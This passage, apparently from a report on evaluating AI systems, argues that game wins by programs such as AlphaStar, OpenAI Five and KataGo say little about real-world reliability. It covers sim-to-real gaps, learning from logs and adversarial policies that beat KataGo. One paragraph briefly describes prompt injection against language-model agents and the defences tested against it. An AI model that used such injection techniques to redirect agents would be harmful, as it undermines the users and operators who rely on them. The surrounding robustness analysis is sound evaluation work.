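| Ataraxos against Niemeijer, without draws | 15–1 | 70% to 99.8% | 74% |
| OpenAI Five against the public | 7,215–42 | 99.2% to 99.6% | 99.25% |

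Real matches break both assumptions. MaNa faced a different agent in each game, and Niemeijer was learning as he played. Sokota and colleagues report that if the two sides were equally strong, the odds of a result as good as theirs would be less than 2.6 in 10,000, but they warn that their games were far from independent. The intervals also don't account for changes in the conditions. MaNa lost 5–0, and that score gave no reason to expect that he would win when AlphaStar had to use a camera.

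### Why a high rank is not high reliability

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of active players. This rank compares its play with theirs and doesn't measure how often it succeeds. AlphaStar could have ranked just as high if every player, itself included, made serious mistakes in every game, whereas a system with 99.8% reliability fails only twice in 1,000 attempts.

Ratings can be turned into win rates, but the answer depends on the opponent. Vinyals and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a player rated r beats one rated s:

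P(win) ≈ Φ((r − s)/568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half when the two ratings are the same. AlphaStar's rating was 6,275 with Protoss and 5,835 with Zerg. The formula gives the Protoss version a more than 99.99% chance of beating someone rated 3,699, who is better than 84% of players. Against TLO, who was rated 6,336, the Protoss version would win about 46% of its games and the Zerg version about 19%, although both versions were Grandmasters.

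A program would need to win 1,497 games in a row to show with 95% confidence that it wins at least 99.8% of its games against even one kind of opponent. The final version of AlphaStar played 90 games on Battle.net and lost some of them.

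## Comparing the game with the real task

Even a fair match shows only what a program can do after training under a game's conditions, which the real job may not offer. AlphaGo had rules that worked as a perfect simulator, indisputable results and as many practice games as DeepMind could pay for. Anyone judging a claim about AI in a factory or a hospital can compare the job with the game on eight points: whether it has an exact simulator, unrestricted restarts, an unambiguous score, a visible state and stable rules, how long an action takes to have an effect, how serious a mistake would be, and how many practice runs are available.

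### How each property helps a program learn

AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, uses an exact simulator to look ahead during a match. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (Stein, 2018) contrasts this with a robot in a building it has never seen, which can't compute a safe path because it doesn't know where the obstacles are. Stein's team made the problem more like a game by having the robot choose which edge of the explored area to head for next, using a learned estimate of the chance that each edge led to the goal. In simulation, it reached the goal much sooner than a robot that treated all unexplored space as empty. But the team designed these "moves" for navigation, and Stein notes that they would be useless for cleaning dishes.

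Unlike a physical robot, a game-playing program can start again immediately after it loses. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) points out that with a robot, it is difficult to reset the scene, provide rewards in real time and keep a partly trained system safe.

Go and Dota 2 both end with a clear winner, but OpenAI still had to use judgement in training its Dota 2 system. Berner and colleagues added rewards for events such as collecting resources, and found them important for success. In most jobs, people can disagree even about how to score the final result. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane tested on the cooling plants of a university and a large commercial building. Energy use gave them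 a natural reward, but the system also had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. The building managers could recognise a violation but found it hard to list every rule in advance, and some combinations of their rules left no permitted action.

In the same project, the state was only partly visible and the rules changed over time. Temperature sensors slowly lost their calibration, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. The chillers, which cool the water, became less efficient as dirt and scale built up, then recovered after cleaning. A policy that was right in spring could therefore be wrong by autumn, even if nobody had changed the plant's design.

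Timescales also varied. A change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but the order in which the chillers switched on could change only every few weeks. Luo and colleagues did not let the program control that order because its timescale was so different.

A mistake in a practice game does no harm, so a program can try reckless moves. Real systems need protection from such experiments. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that in Google's data centres, the local control system verifies each recommended action before carrying it out. Such a check reduces the harm from mistakes, but it also narrows what the program can try and learn from.

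### Five tasks compared

The table applies the eight points to two games and three real tasks: cooling, driving, and drug dosing in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that learns from health records to help doctors choose treatments, and the sepsis entries adapt that example. The cooling entries draw on Luo and colleagues and on *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The driving entries are a judgement based on ordinary features of traffic.

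| Property | Go | StarCraft II | Data-centre cooling | Drug dosing in sepsis | Urban driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | Yes, the rules | Yes, the game software | No, models of heat flow leave large gaps | No | No, simulated road users only approximate real ones |
| Free restarts | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unambiguous score | Yes | Yes | Partly: energy is measurable, but safety limits also count | No, doctors balance benefits against harms | No, drivers balance speed, law and safety |
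| Visible state | All of it | Part of the map | Many sensors, some inaccurate | Part, through tests and monitors | Part, with other people's intentions hidden |
| Stable rules | Yes | Between updates | No, equipment wears and demand changes | No, patients respond differently | No, roads, weather and local habits vary |
| Delay before effects appear | None on the board, but the result comes at the end | Short for most actions, but the result comes at the end | Minutes to weeks | Hours to months | Under a second to minutes |
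| Cost of a mistake in practice | A lost game | A lost game | Overheated servers | Harm to a patient | Injury or death |
| Practice runs | Millions | As many as the computers can run | One plant, running at normal speed | Records of past patients | Vehicles on the road, at normal speed |

StarCraft II is closer to the real world than Go, because players cannot see the whole map and have to act in real time. But AI developers could still run the game software for practice, so every practice game had exactly the same rules as the match.

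Dota 2's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a player acting as often as OpenAI Five did makes about 20,000 decisions in a game. OpenAI didn't need to understand or approximate those rules, because it could run the code. Berner and colleagues even ran practice games at about half speed, since this let them run slightly more than twice as many at once. People play Dota 2 in real time, but OpenAI controlled the game's clock during training, whereas nobody can slow down traffic or an infection to allow more time for computation.

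The rules of video games do change. OpenAI switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before its match against the world champions, and during ten months of training it adapted its network more than twenty times to changes in the game or in its own code. However, the updated game is itself an exact simulator of the new rules, while a hospital that starts using a new drug gets no such simulator.

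### What 45,000 years of practice would take on robots

According to OpenAI (2019), OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself in ten months, at an average of 250 years a day. A single robot that had to collect the same amount of experience in the real world would need 45,000 years. For a fleet of 1,000 robots that share everything they learn, the calculation is

45,000 robot-years ÷ 1,000 robots = 45 years

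This assumes the robots work day and night and never break down. If they run for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, the figure rises to 189 years. To match OpenAI's pace of 250 years a day, a company would need about 91,000 robots running nonstop.

These figures show what it would take to copy OpenAI's training on physical machines. They don't predict how long a robot needs to learn a particular job, which may be much simpler than Dota 2 or may suit a method that learns from less data. OpenAI acknowledged that gathering so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation. It also pointed to a way around this, having used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block entirely in simulation before running the policy on the physical hand.

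Cooling plants produce data even more slowly than robots. Luo and colleagues received one set of readings every five minutes, or 288 a day. OpenAI Five learned from about two million frames of play every two seconds, and one plant would take 19 years to produce that many sets of readings. The building managers expected the system to match the existing controller within a few weeks.

### Nine challenges outside games

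Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, drew on their own attempts to apply reinforcement learning to real systems. They describe nine challenges:

1. The program has to learn on the live system from few samples.
2. Sensors, equipment or rewards respond late. A recommendation service may wait weeks to learn whether a user liked a suggestion.
3. There are many inputs and possible actions. The same service may have millions of items to choose from.
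4. Some limits must never, or only rarely, be broken, such as a maximum temperature or dose.
5. Part of the situation is hidden, random or changing, like the wear inside a motor.
6. The owner has several goals, or cannot state the goal exactly.
7. Decisions have to arrive on time, which means within milliseconds for some software and within minutes for a building.
8. The program may have to learn from fixed logs of what an earlier controller or human operator did.
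9. Operators need to understand why the system acts as it does, especially after a failure.

The list overlaps with the eight points of comparison but adds demands that a game result rarely tests, such as explaining a decision. It comes from experienced practitioners, not a survey of failed projects, so it doesn't show how often each challenge stops a deployment.

The team then tested the first eight challenges on four simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart, and walking with a two-legged body, a four-legged body and a humanoid. They used two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, which were among the best available for such tasks. They trained each algorithm on every task for 30,000 episodes and repeated the training from five random starting points.

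The researchers delayed actions, observations or rewards by a set number of steps. They added random noise to the sensors and actions, froze some sensor readings, and replaced others with a default value. They also changed physical features such as the length of the pole or the damping of the joints, and gave the program extra inputs of random numbers. To imitate a slow computer, they made the program repeat each action for several steps.

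Some of these difficulties mattered much more than others. The extra inputs did little harm. Delayed observations and actions quickly reduced performance, whereas rewards had to arrive about 100 steps late before performance fell much on most tasks. When the physical features of a task changed after training, D4PG's policy often failed completely.

Competing goals called for a compromise. The researchers combined the reward for the task, r_b, with the number of safety constraints the program satisfied, r_c:

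r = (1 − α)r_b + αr_c

A larger α puts more weight on the constraints. As α increased, violations soon fell, but when it was too high, the program neglected the task. Someone still has to choose α, and a game result doesn't show how much output to give up to avoid breaking a safety limit.

To test learning from logs, the researchers recorded policies that performed at about 75% of their full level. D4PG failed to learn any of the four tasks from these logs. An algorithm designed to learn from logs did reasonably well with the two-legged and four-legged bodies but failed on the other two tasks.

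### How the difficulties add up

The most useful result for a buyer comes from combining the difficulties. In the easy combination, actions and observations arrived three steps late, rewards arrived ten steps late, and each sensor fault had a 1% chance of occurring and lasted one step. The combination also included slight noise, ten meaningless inputs and a small variation in the physical features. The algorithms came close to their best performance when they faced any one of these difficulties alone. The table gives D4PG's average scores when it faced all of them at once.

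| Task | No added difficulty | Easy combination | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walking | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walking | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid walking | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

Even under the easy combination, D4PG's score fell by 21% with the four-legged body, 44% with the cart, 48% with the two-legged body and 89% with the humanoid. DMPO did worse on all four tasks, and its humanoid score fell from 788 to about 1. A supplier that has tested its system against late signals and faulty sensors separately therefore cannot assume that the system will work when both problems occur together.

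The combined tests were easier than most real tasks in some ways, because they left out the safety constraints and competing goals and gave the algorithms far more practice than most live systems could. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also used general algorithms with no special means of handling the problems being tested, which made good scores harder to achieve. The scores show how fragile good results in a clean simulation could be in 2020, though later methods might do better.

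### MuZero's learned model

MuZero, a DeepMind program, is one answer to the objection that real tasks have no exact simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes how it plans without being given the rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a model learned from experience for all three.

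The model has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as the last few board positions, into a set of numbers called the internal state, s⁰. The second takes an internal state and a possible action a, and computes the immediate reward r and the next internal state:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The third part estimates from each internal state which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to turn out. To train the model, the team ran it through five consecutive moves from a game MuZero had played. They then adjusted its weights to bring its predictions closer to the actual rewards, the moves the search had favoured and the eventual result. The internal state doesn't have to look like a board, because it only has to contain the information needed for these predictions.

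MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model was good enough to support searches about 100 times longer than those used in training. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

A learned model can therefore replace the rules during the search, but MuZero still needs a real environment to practise in. In Go, that environment is a program that applies the rules, supplies the legal moves in the current position and reports who won. A power station that used MuZero in the same way would have to provide the experience itself, including the results of bad decisions. The method also needs a measurable reward. The 2019 version did not address games with hidden information or model random outcomes.

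MuZero also needed a lot of practice. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or about 10.6 years of play at the normal 60 frames a second. A second version reused old games to learn more from each one and needed only 200 million frames, or 39 days. Its median score was much lower, at 731% of the human level compared with 2,041% for the full version, but that tradeoff might suit a company that can't collect ten years of data.

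The model is also least reliable for evaluating unfamiliar behaviour, which is where a company might most want to use it. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero on three simple simulated tasks and compared its predictions with the true results. The predictions became less accurate as the behaviour being evaluated moved away from the behaviour that had produced the training data. MuZero's search favours moves to which its policy already assigns a high probability, and the model tends to be more accurate for those moves. This reduces the damage from errors but also limits how much planning can improve on what the program already does. MuZero has been used outside games, for video compression, but a buyer with a different problem would need to know how well its model performs on actions that the current operators never take.

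### Learning from logs

If practice on the live system is too dangerous or slow, a program can try to learn from records of past operation. Luo and colleagues found that records alone were not enough, because theirs came from a controller that followed fixed rules and often took the same action. A model could predict energy use well while ignoring the actions, which made it useless for choosing between them. The team wrote tests to check models against engineering knowledge, such as how energy use should change when the chilled water is half a degree warmer. They also came to favour data from their own program, which had tried a wider range of actions.

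Zhan and colleagues have since trained a controller for a commercial data centre in China entirely from logs, without a simulator. They first trained a model of how heat moves through the server room, and required its forward and backward predictions to agree, because the basic laws of physics work the same way forward and backward in time. They then trained a policy to save energy and keep temperatures safe, with penalties for actions that differed too much from the logged ones or for which the model's forward and backward predictions disagreed. The operator first let the controller run four of a room's eleven cooling units, then six and finally all of them. The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours, with energy savings of 14–21% and no safety violations.

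This is a clear advance on the results from 2020, when standard algorithms struggled to learn simulated walking from logs. But it depended on the researchers' knowledge of the task, because they used the layout of the room and a basic symmetry of physics to make up for limited data. In a smaller test room with 22 servers, two rival methods let the temperature rise above the safety limit. A hospital could also supply logs, but no equally simple law describes how a patient responds to a drug.

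Hafner and colleagues combined logs with a learned simulator. Their program, Dreamer 4, was trained on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. It learned a world model, a network that predicts what will appear on the screen after each mouse or keyboard action. The program then practised inside this model and did not play the actual game until its evaluation. It was the first program trained this way to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and some 24,000 actions.

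Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from recordings, found diamonds in only 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour attempts, although it made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine them, in 29%. An earlier version of Dreamer practised in the game itself. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained copy of that version found diamonds within 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 needed no live trial and error, but it still needed a great deal of data, since its recordings contain about 183 million frames at 20 frames a second.

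Some of that data could be cheaper to collect. When Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer 4's world model the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it still gained most of the accuracy that a full record provided. Ordinary video, which doesn't record keystrokes or motor commands, might therefore supply much of what a simulator needs. But the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items a player was carrying sometimes changed for no reason. The team also trained a model on robot video and let people steer the imagined robot. This tested the model's predictions, but not a policy on a physical machine.

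Cooling is the most favourable of the three real tasks, because its main cost is easy to measure and operators can hand over control one unit at a time. Even there, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

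## Testing how a winning system fails

A match score or a rating is an average over the opponents a program happened to meet. Worst-case performance is how badly the program does on the inputs or opponents that suit it least, and a good average puts almost no limit on it. Suppose a Go program wins every game except against the one opponent in 1,000 who knows a certain trick, and it beats that opponent only 3% of the time. Its overall win rate is

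0.999 × 100% + 0.001 × 3% = 99.9%

but its worst-case win rate is 3%. The 99.9% figure alone would not distinguish this program from one with no serious weakness.

There were reasons to think Go programs would not have such a gap. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers had also argued that games like Go become more orderly as skill rises, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will nearly always beat C.

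### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest openly available Go program, and it learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained solely to beat it. These attackers had to follow the normal rules of Go, but during training the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, without seeing its weights.

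The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost almost every game against the full program, so the team started with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, the team switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search further.

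A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The team then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

When the team repeated the training against this protected version, they found a more serious weakness. A player captures a group of stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker drew KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's own groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring, so anyone relying on it would have had almost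 no warning.

This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one pass of the tree search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games (a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 84%). Training the attacker used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

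The attacker was so poor at Go that amateurs could beat it, yet it could beat KataGo, a program strong enough to beat professionals.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent.

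Shin Jinseo beat KataGo in 2026 after receiving two stones, whereas Pelrine had given KataGo nine. According to 观察者网, the two stones gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and Shin won it by avoiding fights and holding territory. That match measured KataGo's strength in ordinary play, while Pelrine's games tested it against an opponent who knew its weakness.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the cyclic method against four more programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but the team knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before its deliberate search found it.

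### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new version had won all 50 of its games against the original attacker using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with about half the computation of its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the retrained KataGo, which used 4,096 visits per move.

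Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The original attacker won no games against one defended version, but retraining it raised its win rate to 92% and took 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. After KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to its training data, the researchers trained another cyclic attacker that beat the updated version.

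The second defence was automated. For nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then used less than 5% of the defender's computation to train a new attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo should be superhuman. The attacker from the final round, which had used 26% of the defender's computation, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

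For the third defence, the team changed the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board mainly in small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program reached the level of top human players but was still vulnerable to a cyclic attack.

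The table lists the results by how much search the defender used. The 27% figure comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Two-stone attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
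| Added positions, December 2023 version | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Later cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

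More search helped a great deal against some attackers. For example, it cut the fresh attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%, but testing against only that attacker would have made the defence look much better than it was.

In a comment on the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explained why the repairs didn't carry over. Cyclic fights differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the condition of the groups around it and many other details, so there are a huge number of possible combinations. These fights are also rare in self-play, so the network gets little practice with them. An attacker needs to find only one combination that the network misjudges, and then has little reason to look for others.

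### Go programs in 2026

Researchers have made Go programs harder to beat in this way, but they haven't solved the problem. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more of them. Wu still calls the research problem unsolved, since some unusual combination can always defeat the network, whereas people can usually understand the idea after a few examples.

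Changing the network's design may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining convolutional and transformer layers reduced the estimated probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. But the test used 24 recorded games by the original attacker. KataGo's first defence also worked against that attacker, then failed once the attacker had trained against it.

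The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results for cyclic attacks. It would be useful to train a new attacker against these networks, since the earlier vision transformer was also a strong player.

Searching for weaknesses may come to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes a method called MADRID that looks for varied situations in which a program fails, without training an opponent. Tseng and colleagues identified the computation needed to find attacks as the main obstacle to better defences. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

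### How far the warning applies

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system. KataGo is far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the program can become harder to exploit without losing ordinary strength. If robustness is this difficult in Go, they expect it to be even harder in open-ended applications. Wang and colleagues write that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could have dire consequences.

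This result is a good reason not to treat a high win rate as evidence of reliability. It is weaker evidence of how often deployed systems will fail, because Go also makes attacks easy. The researchers could play as many games as their computing resources allowed against an exact copy of their target, and losing a game had no consequences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

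How far the warning applies depends on how much access attackers have. Outsiders can't submit millions of test inputs to a controller that runs only on its owner's private network, but they can download public software, or buy a product and test it at home. Keeping code secret gives limited protection once someone has found a weakness in a similar system. The cyclic method worked against FineArt even though its code was closed, so a company that adapts an open model should expect attackers to practise on the original.

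Another reply is that most applications have no opponent. Nobody normally gains by making a cooling plant or a crop-sorting machine fail. KataGo's years of ordinary use suggest that a serious weakness can go unnoticed when nobody is looking for it. For systems without an opponent, the main concern is how often a dangerous combination of conditions occurs by chance.

Even a very rare failure can matter if a system makes many decisions. If one set of sensor readings in 100,000 led to a serious error, a cooling plant that produced 288 sets a day, as in the trial by Luo and colleagues, would have about one such error a year. A thousand such plants would have nearly three a day. Systems used in fraud detection, trading or military planning also face opponents who profit from finding their mistakes.

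Defences also increase the computation an attack requires. The new attacker in the Go experiments needed about 1,400 days of computation on one graphics processor, or two weeks on 100 of them. That might protect an online game from casual cheats, but not a bank from a well-funded criminal group. The protection also depended partly on deeper search, which a system that must respond within milliseconds may not have time for. Not every attacker needs to do all that computation, because Pelrine learned the original method from game records.

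Where opponents are likely, a fixed limit on what the system can do may be safer than training it to recognise attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences for language-model agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, using an attack program that adapted to each defence. The strongest defences limited the sources of information the agent could act on, instead of trying to detect malicious text. The rule about passing in Go was a similar limit. It completely stopped the first attack but did nothing about the second.

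### Who tried to break it

Anyone using a headline game result to support a deployment should ask who tried to make the system fail. Strong players trying to win in the usual way are a poor substitute for people looking for weaknesses. Testers also need to adapt their attacks to the version being proposed for deployment, because a system that resists old attacks may have learned to resist only those.

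The next question is what access the testers had. Pim Niemeijer could study Ataraxos only by playing Stratego against it, while Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network as often as they liked. Testers should have at least as much access as a real attacker could get. If the application has no likely attacker, testers should instead be free to try rare combinations of faults and operating conditions.

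The attackers' effort also matters, measured in working time, number of attempts and computation. Even OpenAI Five's short public trial was long enough for some teams to beat it. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if it was short or the method got stuck. In the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, three of the nine defended versions did well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat all nine. The team concluded that those three had been lucky in the attackers they faced and were no more robust than the last version.

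## Moving from simulation to physical machines

KataGo's weakness stayed hidden until someone looked for it. A robot trained in a simulator can fail without any opponent, because the simulator never matches the real machine exactly. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on real equipment. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define it as

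G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

where π is the policy and ψ is a measure of performance, which has to be the same in both places.

The gap between performance in simulation and on a physical machine can be very large. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) tested OpenAI policies that turned a block to one target position after another. They counted how many targets, up to 50, a policy reached before it dropped the block or ran out of time. One policy averaged 42.5 targets in the simulator and 2.7 on the physical hand, a gap (G) of 39.8.

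Simulations differ from the real world in several ways. Real sensors are noisy and miss things that a simulator provides perfectly. Motors respond late, while in most simulators an action takes effect immediately. Real objects slide, bend and bounce differently from simulated ones, and a reward designed in a simulator may not account for situations that arise only in the real world.

### Four ways to narrow the gap

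Engineers usually begin by measuring the machine and correcting the simulator. When OpenAI's team sent the same series of commands to the physical hand and the simulated one, the lower part of a physical finger bent before the tip, as it does in a human hand, but both parts of a simulated finger moved about equally. The team added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers, then adjusted the simulator's settings to match the recorded movements as closely as possible.

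Some objects are too complicated to measure fully. The 26 outer pieces of a Rubik's cube rub, flex and lock against each other, and OpenAI's team made only a rough attempt to match a real cube in simulation. They relied instead on domain randomisation, training the policy in many versions of the simulator that varied such properties as friction, weight and delay. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work on the real machine.

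Too little variation in the simulated properties leaves the policy unprepared, while too much can make training unstable, as Da and colleagues point out. OpenAI automated the choice of how much to vary each property. Training started with only the measured values. The software then repeatedly set one property to the edge of its current range, chose the others at random and recorded how well the policy did. It widened the range if the average result at that edge was good enough and narrowed it if the result was poor. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real figure is about 9.8) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

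The table gives the average number of targets reached in the block task, from 500 trials in the simulator and 10 on the hand.

| How the team set the ranges | Simulator | Physical hand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 39.8 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
| Automatically, longer and larger training run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 14.7 |

Of the first two policies, the one with hand-set ranges scored higher in simulation, partly because the simulator test used nearly the same ranges, but the other did about five times as well on the physical hand. A supplier's simulator scores may therefore be a poor guide even for choosing between two versions of the same product.

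The software that located the cube from camera images had the same problem. When it was trained without randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, its error in judging the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

Another method is to train with extra information and then remove it. A simulator contains exact values that no real sensor could supply, such as the shape and slipperiness of the ground under a robot's foot. Tang and colleagues describe how developers of four-legged robots train a "teacher" policy with this information, then train a "student" to choose similar actions using realistic sensor readings. Only the student runs on the robot.

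The extra information can also go to a critic, a value network used only during training. Engineers can give the critic exact data while the policy gets noisy readings. OpenAI gave its critic, but not its policy, the true positions and speeds of everything in the simulation.

Engineers can also add learned corrections to the simulator. They run the real machine, record where its behaviour differs from the simulator's prediction, and train a model to predict the difference:

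next state = physics formula + learned correction

This works only in conditions similar to those in the recordings. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the engineers behind the table tennis robot Ace did not discover that their model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots until stronger opponents began to hit harder smashes. The robot's returns landed on the table in the simulator but flew too far in reality.

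### OpenAI's robot hand

The Rubik's cube project directly tested the claim that methods developed for games also work on physical machines, because OpenAI trained a robot hand with the same software it had used for its Dota 2 program. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

Standard software calculated the sequence of turns needed to solve the puzzle, and the policy learned only to carry them out with the fingers of one hand. Akkaya and colleagues tested it on a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns, the most that any scrambled cube requires. The hand often had to flip the whole cube between turns to put another face on top, which brought the total to 43 steps.

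The best policy completed all 43 steps in two of ten trials and at least half of them in six. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* later reported a success rate of about 20% to 60%, but 20% was for the full sequence and 60% was for at least half of it. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% rate is 3% to 56%.

Those results also depended on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, it never completed the full sequence in ten trials and got halfway in only two.

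Long tasks magnify small error rates. If every step has the same chance of success, p, and the steps are independent, a 20% chance of finishing all 43 means

p⁴³ = 0.20, so p = 96.3%

That is one failure in about 27 steps. To finish 99% of the time, the hand could fail only once in about 4,300 steps. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they were not, since the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial or after getting stuck. It still roughly shows how far an impressive demonstration can be from reliable work.

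The project did produce a policy that could adapt. It had a form of memory, and in simulation the time it took to flip the cube fell from about 5.6 seconds to 4 as it handled the cube. When the researchers disabled a random joint in the simulated hand, failures rose sharply and then declined as the policy adjusted. In tests on the physical hand, they tied its fingers together, put a rubber glove on it and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each condition, although the team did not measure how often it failed.

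In a less publicised test, the team reran a block-turning policy from their previous study on their current equipment, and its average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0. They presumed that changes to the hand and the simulation were responsible. Both averages came from few trials, but a company that replaces a robot's part or updates its software would still need to test the policy again.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba revealed the decision the following year. He told an interviewer that AI made huge progress wherever there was plenty of data, and that a shortage of data was holding robotics back. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) quotes him saying the team had expected to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning".

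Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought OpenAI would have continued if it had been a robotics company, so the closure doesn't show that the method could go no further. But the company with the best access to the Dota 2 training system did see quicker returns elsewhere. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reported that when OpenAI began hiring for robotics again in 2024, it wanted engineers to train multimodal language models for its partners' robots.

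### Drone racing

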